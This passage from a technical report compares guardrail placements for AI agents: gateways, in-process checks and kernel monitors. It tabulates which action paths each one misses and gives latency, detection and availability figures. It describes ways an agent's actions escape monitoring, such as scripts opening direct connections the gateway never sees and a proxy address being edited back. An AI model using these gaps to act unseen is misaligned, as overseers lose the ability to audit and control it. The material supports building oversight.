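Three more designs run checks inside the agent's software. One uses the agent's own permission system, another combines that system with a simple gateway, and the third runs a policy engine before each tool call. All three cover the same paths, so they share a column in the table. The last design puts the check in the kernel.

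| Action path | Simple gateway | Gateway, direct network access blocked | The same, with local tools routed through it | In-process designs | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool changes only the process's memory | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked | Missed |
| A tool's code directly uses a file or socket | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| The agent starts another program | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked |
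| A program keeps running after the call ends | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| The agent or its program connects directly to the network | Missed | Prevented | Prevented | Missed | Checked |
| The agent uses a local helper program | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| The agent calls a tool over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| The agent calls a local tool through its input and output | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
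| The agent calls a tool over another local channel | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| One tool calls another | Depends | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| The agent delegates to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| The agent gives a job to a scheduler | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends |
| Software acts on the model's text without a tool call | Missed | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
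| The agent sends a tool server another kind of request | Depends | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| A tool server sends a request back to the agent | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |

"Prevented" means something other than the policy, such as a network filter, blocks the action. "Depends" means the result varies with how the operator connects the parts.

By this analysis, the simple gateway checks one of the 15 paths. The most complete gateway checks three and prevents one, the in-process designs check five, and the kernel checks 13. Moving a check out of the agent's process can therefore reduce coverage, even though it makes the check harder to disable.

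Suppose a triage agent can run scripts to collect evidence, and one script contacts the staff directory and disables the account "m.silva". A gateway that checks only HTTP tool calls has no record of the change. If the script runs through a tool connected to the gateway, the gateway receives the request to run it but not the connection the script then opens. An operator who reads only the gateway's log would conclude that nobody had changed the account.

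The directory still rejects the script's request if only the executor has the password. But the script could send out log data it can already read, so the operator also has to restrict the agent's access to the network and files.

A narrow triage agent that can't start programs or use a scheduler doesn't need checks on those actions. Removing an unnecessary tool is often simpler than checking everything it might do.

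### What the test runs showed

Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table comes from analysis. In their test, a script replayed the same 15 individual actions every time, without a language model. Seven were tool calls. The other eight, such as writing a file, starting a program or reading a credential, went straight to the operating system or the network. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its records with those of the control under test.

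The in-process designs checked all seven tool calls but missed all eight direct actions. The most complete gateway also checked the tool calls, and its network filter stopped two of the direct actions. ActPlane, the kernel control tested, checked seven direct actions but missed every tool call and one network message, which its current version doesn't monitor.

A kernel check could therefore cover the 13 paths in the table if it monitored the right operations, but ActPlane covered fewer. In these runs, ActPlane and the in-process designs together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers didn't test that combination.

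These results measure coverage, not security. Nobody tried to disable the checks, so the tests could not expose the main weakness of the in-process designs. The results also count an action as covered if a control checks it, even when the control's policy wrongly allows it.

The kernel also has the least information about what an action means. For a request to disable "m.silva", the kernel might record that a program connected to the directory server, but not which account the request named or which alert prompted it. It records the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine too. Kernel checks suit rules such as "the agent's programs may not read this key file", but not a rule about when to disable an employee's account.

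An in-process check can read the tool call and the session directly from memory. A gateway receives the tool's name and arguments, so the agent or another system has to supply any other context. But a shared gateway can compare activity across agents. If ten agents each propose blocking five addresses in an hour, the gateway can count all 50 blocks, while an in-process check can count only its own agent's five.

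### The network trip and the model call

The delay a guardrail check adds depends much more on whether it uses a language model than on where it runs, although people often object that a separate service is slow.

Son measured both kinds of check in the same system. The fixed rules and the log entry took 11.3 microseconds per tool call, while the model check took 358 milliseconds with a 7-billion-parameter model, about 30,000 times as long. Moving fixed rules into a separate program adds some delay, but only about one millisecond per change in SoundGate.

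Removing the model check would save time but can weaken the guardrail. Son tested the system on 37 dangerous requests and 64 harmless ones, and scored it by F1, which combines the share of dangerous requests it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct (1 is perfect). Without the model check, the score fell from 0.789 to 0.357. The test was small, and rules written for a short list of typed actions might do better, but an operator shouldn't assume the fastest check is good enough.

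Model calls can make a guardrail slow. In the proxy of Koutidis and colleagues, raising detection from 25.0% to 94.5% of the test attacks increased the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, and one call in 20 took more than 27 seconds.

A request that passes the proxy needs three model calls in sequence. The first screens the input, the second produces the agent's answer and the third screens that answer. These calls took about 4.7 seconds each on average, compared with 0.31 seconds for the bare classification call, because they had longer prompts and wrote more text. The whole system ran on one computer, so distance between machines can't explain the delay.

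They also tried to make the proxy cheaper:

| Setup | Attacks detected | Model calls per request | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proxy | 94.5% | 3.00 | 14.14 s |
| Text rules, then the full proxy | 95.0% | 2.88 | 14.11 s |
| Small model first, full proxy only for suspicious requests | 58.0% | 1.15 | 0.18 s |

The third setup is about 78 times faster than the full proxy, but it missed 84 of the 200 attacks, while the full proxy missed 11. It is faster because the small model can clear a request without further review. When the full proxy reviewed the requests that the small model had cleared, detection rose to 95.0%, but each request then needed an average of 3.64 model calls, more than with the full proxy alone.

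The text rules can't cause this problem because they only block requests and never mark one as safe. They also save little time, since most requests are harmless and still need all three calls. Koutidis and colleagues suggest combining the two screening calls into one and reusing verdicts for similar log entries.

A 14-second delay is acceptable if a person has to approve the action anyway. In the live test, the agent took 19 to 58 seconds to turn an alert into a proposed action. But 14 seconds would be far too long for a check that runs each time an employee logs in.

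### How long a single judgement takes

A model that checks each action once can be much faster. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge tool calls before they run. Each check took 599.9 milliseconds. A task needed 4.22 checks on average, which added 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the task's total time. If each check also needed a one-millisecond trip to another program, that would add only about four milliseconds per task.

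Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a separate model, the same size as the agent, to decide whether to execute an action, ask a person or refuse. This guard took 1.57 seconds per step and the agent took 3.75 seconds, so adding the guard made each step about 42% longer. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware, but it returned only "safe" or "unsafe". Safety Sentry also gave a reason for its decision and, when it asked a person, a question for them to answer.

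A network trip matters more when the time limit is short. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a text guardrail that Uber runs for its customer-facing agents, with a target response time of less than 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by outside companies couldn't meet the target consistently because of the network and the providers' serving systems. Uber therefore runs its own model, which has a median response time of 95 milliseconds.

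| Check | Time per check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules measured by Son | 0.0113 ms | Allow or deny |
| Classifier used by Pal and colleagues | 95 ms (median) | Allow or block |
| Llama Guard 3, measured by Chen and colleagues | 150 ms | Safe or unsafe |
| Model check measured by Son | 358 ms | Safe or dangerous |
| StepGuard, measured by Zheng and colleagues | 600 ms | A judgement and the type of risk |
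| ToolSafe's guard, measured by Zheng and colleagues | 916 ms | A safety rating and analysis |
| Safety Sentry, measured by Chen and colleagues | 1,570 ms | Execute, ask or refuse, with a reason |

These tests used different hardware, prompts and tasks, so the table isn't a ranking of the guards. StepGuard was faster than Safety Sentry even though it generated about 196 tokens (pieces of words) per check, compared with Safety Sentry's 78 or so. Both models have 4 billion parameters, so the hardware and the software that ran them probably explain much of the difference.

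A slower guard can let more attacks through. When Zheng and colleagues compared guards on the AgentDojo benchmark, 1.2% of attacks succeeded with StepGuard and 6.2% with ToolSafe's slower guard. The agent completed slightly fewer tasks with StepGuard, 90.7% compared with 92.8%. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests from users, StepGuard reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 70.9% to 52.8%.

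The case for putting the whole check inside the agent is also weaker when the check uses a large model. Uber's classifier has about 30 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, so one copy needs about 30 gigabytes of memory. Twenty agents with their own copies would need 600 gigabytes. Most teams would share one copy on a server, so even an "in-process" guardrail would have to make a network call. This adds the delay of a remote service, while code inside the agent's process still controls whether the call is made and whether its result is followed.

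### When the validator is down

A separate service adds another component that can fail. Suppose the agent and the validator each work 99.9% of the time. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so each is down for about 43 of them. Because the validator must fail closed, an action can proceed only when both work. If they fail independently, the share of time they are both available is:

A = 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001

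The system is therefore unavailable for about 86 minutes in 30 days, twice as long as the agent alone. Adding a separate executor, a log and a database of used approvals, each also available 99.9% of the time, would raise the total to about 216 minutes.

Running a second copy of the validator would help a lot. If either copy can handle every request, the pair fails only when both are down:

1 − 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.999999

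The validators would then add less than three seconds of downtime in 30 days, bringing the total for the agent and validators back to about 43 minutes. This assumes the copies fail for unrelated reasons. They can fail together if both load the same faulty policy or depend on the same database.

Giving each agent its own sidecar spreads outages over time. If 20 agents share one gateway and it is down for 43 minutes, they all stop together. With sidecars of the same availability, each agent still loses 43 minutes, but usually at a different time. For about 14 hours in total, at least one sidecar would be down, but the other agents would mostly keep working. A security team might prefer sidecars because an attack is less likely to coincide with an outage of every agent.

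Failures may not be random in practice, because an attack can produce thousands of alerts and overload a shared validator just when the team needs it. One faulty agent can also overload it by repeating requests, so the service needs a separate request limit for each agent. Son sets limits for each agent and tool, such as ten web requests per second.

An in-process check avoids the extra downtime only if it can decide locally. Son's system runs its rules and its model on the same machine and still denies every tool call if the model is unavailable. A library that depends on a remote model would fail the same way during a network outage.

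A validator can also appear to work when it isn't enforcing anything. Before each test, Toyoda and colleagues sent the control an action it had to refuse, and continued only after it refused and recorded the decision. A security team can run the same check after each restart, because a program that responds to an ordinary status request may still have failed to load its policy.

### Managing one policy for many agents

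A shared service makes it easier to change rules quickly. If a company decides that no agent may disable an administrator's account, the service's owner can add the rule once. If the guardrails are libraries inside each agent's process, the change must reach every agent, and an agent that hasn't updated will follow the old rules. Libraries can download their rules from a central store, which removes much of this advantage, but someone still has to confirm that each agent has the current version.

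At Uber, one model serves several agents, and each agent has a written specification of what it may and may not do. Pal and colleagues also considered a classifier trained on examples from particular agents. It performed worse on new agents and needed retraining when an agent's permitted tasks changed, whereas the owner can edit a written specification and keep the same model.

The specification still has to match the agent. For a new agent, a language model drafts it from the agent's code and product requirements. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, judging real requests without enforcing its decisions, and the team adds legitimate requests that the draft didn't cover. Any change to the agent's tools or instructions may require another revision.

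Pal and colleagues tested a guardrail with three different specifications on 2,180 messages about email, team chat, banking and travel. With only a general description of the agent, the guardrail approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. A list of permitted tasks reduced this to 9.9%. After one revision based on the guardrail's mistakes, the rate fell to 4.7%. The guardrail blocked about 3.7% of legitimate messages in all three cases.

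A list of prohibited tasks alone performed much worse, letting through 49.0% of the messages it should have blocked. Adding prohibited tasks to the revised list of permitted ones raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. These results support starting a triage agent with a list of permitted actions and reviewing mistakes in shadow mode before adding more rules.

The experiment favours the guardrail because the same lists determined both its decisions and the correct answers. The guardrail also checks only the user's messages and the agent's replies, not the actions in between. The results are therefore evidence about maintaining a central policy, but they don't show whether the guardrail would stop a wrong firewall change.

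Uber also traded some strictness for speed when it chose a model for one of its agents. In a comparison, the chosen model approved 15% of adversarial requests, while a slower model with a median time of 150 milliseconds approved 7%. The chosen model met the time target and accepted at least 99% of legitimate requests. A company that allowed more time for each check could have chosen the stricter model.

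A central service can also apply different levels of caution without training separate models. Safety Sentry estimates the probability of executing an action, p(execute), and of asking a person, p(ask). Unless refusal is at least as likely as either, it computes:

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

It executes the action if q is at least a threshold the operator sets, and otherwise asks a person, so a higher threshold leads to more questions. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the threshold that best balanced unnecessary questions against missed ones was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing system. With a shared service, the operator can store one number per system and change it without modifying the agents.

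Central control also makes mistakes spread faster. An incorrect rule in a shared service can wrongly block or approve actions from every agent that uses it, rather than just one. The service therefore needs a way to test a policy on past proposals, introduce it for a few agents first and restore the previous version quickly.

### The work of running it

A proxy can be easy to add. Koutidis and colleagues connected their agent to one by changing the address it used for the language model, without changing its code. But anyone who can edit that address can change it back, so the operator has to block the agent's direct connection to the model. Otherwise, the proxy works only while the address is set correctly.

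Kernel checks can require more specialised maintenance. ActPlane failed to load on two of the kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so they kept the test machine on a third. A security team that installs kernel updates promptly would have to test the check with each update. If it doesn't load, the team must either delay the update or run without the check.

Existing agent software may already provide part of the design. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu Wei, 2026) examined 70 public projects and found that moderate isolation was common but high-assurance auditing was rare. A team that keeps its checks inside the agent may still have to build a separate, reliable log.

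### Why use both placements?

An in-process check and a separate service can do different jobs. If the triage agent proposes blocking "203.0.113.999", which isn't a valid address, a library in the agent's process can report the error immediately, without a network trip or a model call. If the agent proposes disabling "m.silva", the library can confirm that the request is complete, but the service should decide whether the policy allows it.

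The library may reject a proposal early, but it must not be able to approve one. If an attacker disables the library, the validator receives more bad proposals but applies the same rules.

In Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, adding a simple gateway to the agent's own permission system didn't increase the number of paths checked. They conclude that such combinations add information but no coverage. They are right about coverage, but their comparison doesn't measure what happens after an attacker takes over the agent's process, when the gateway may be the only check still working.

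They recommend combining controls at different levels, such as checks in the agent's software and monitoring in the kernel. Jing's results support this, since the sandbox blocked attacks that the policy gate had allowed.

Each additional check can wrongly refuse legitimate work, and two model checks in sequence would roughly double the delay. An operator can limit both problems by using fixed rules in the library and putting any model in the shared service. The library and the service should also take their formats and lists from the same source. Otherwise, an update might let the service accept a new action while old libraries keep rejecting it, and the service's log would not show the problem because the rejected proposals would never reach the service.
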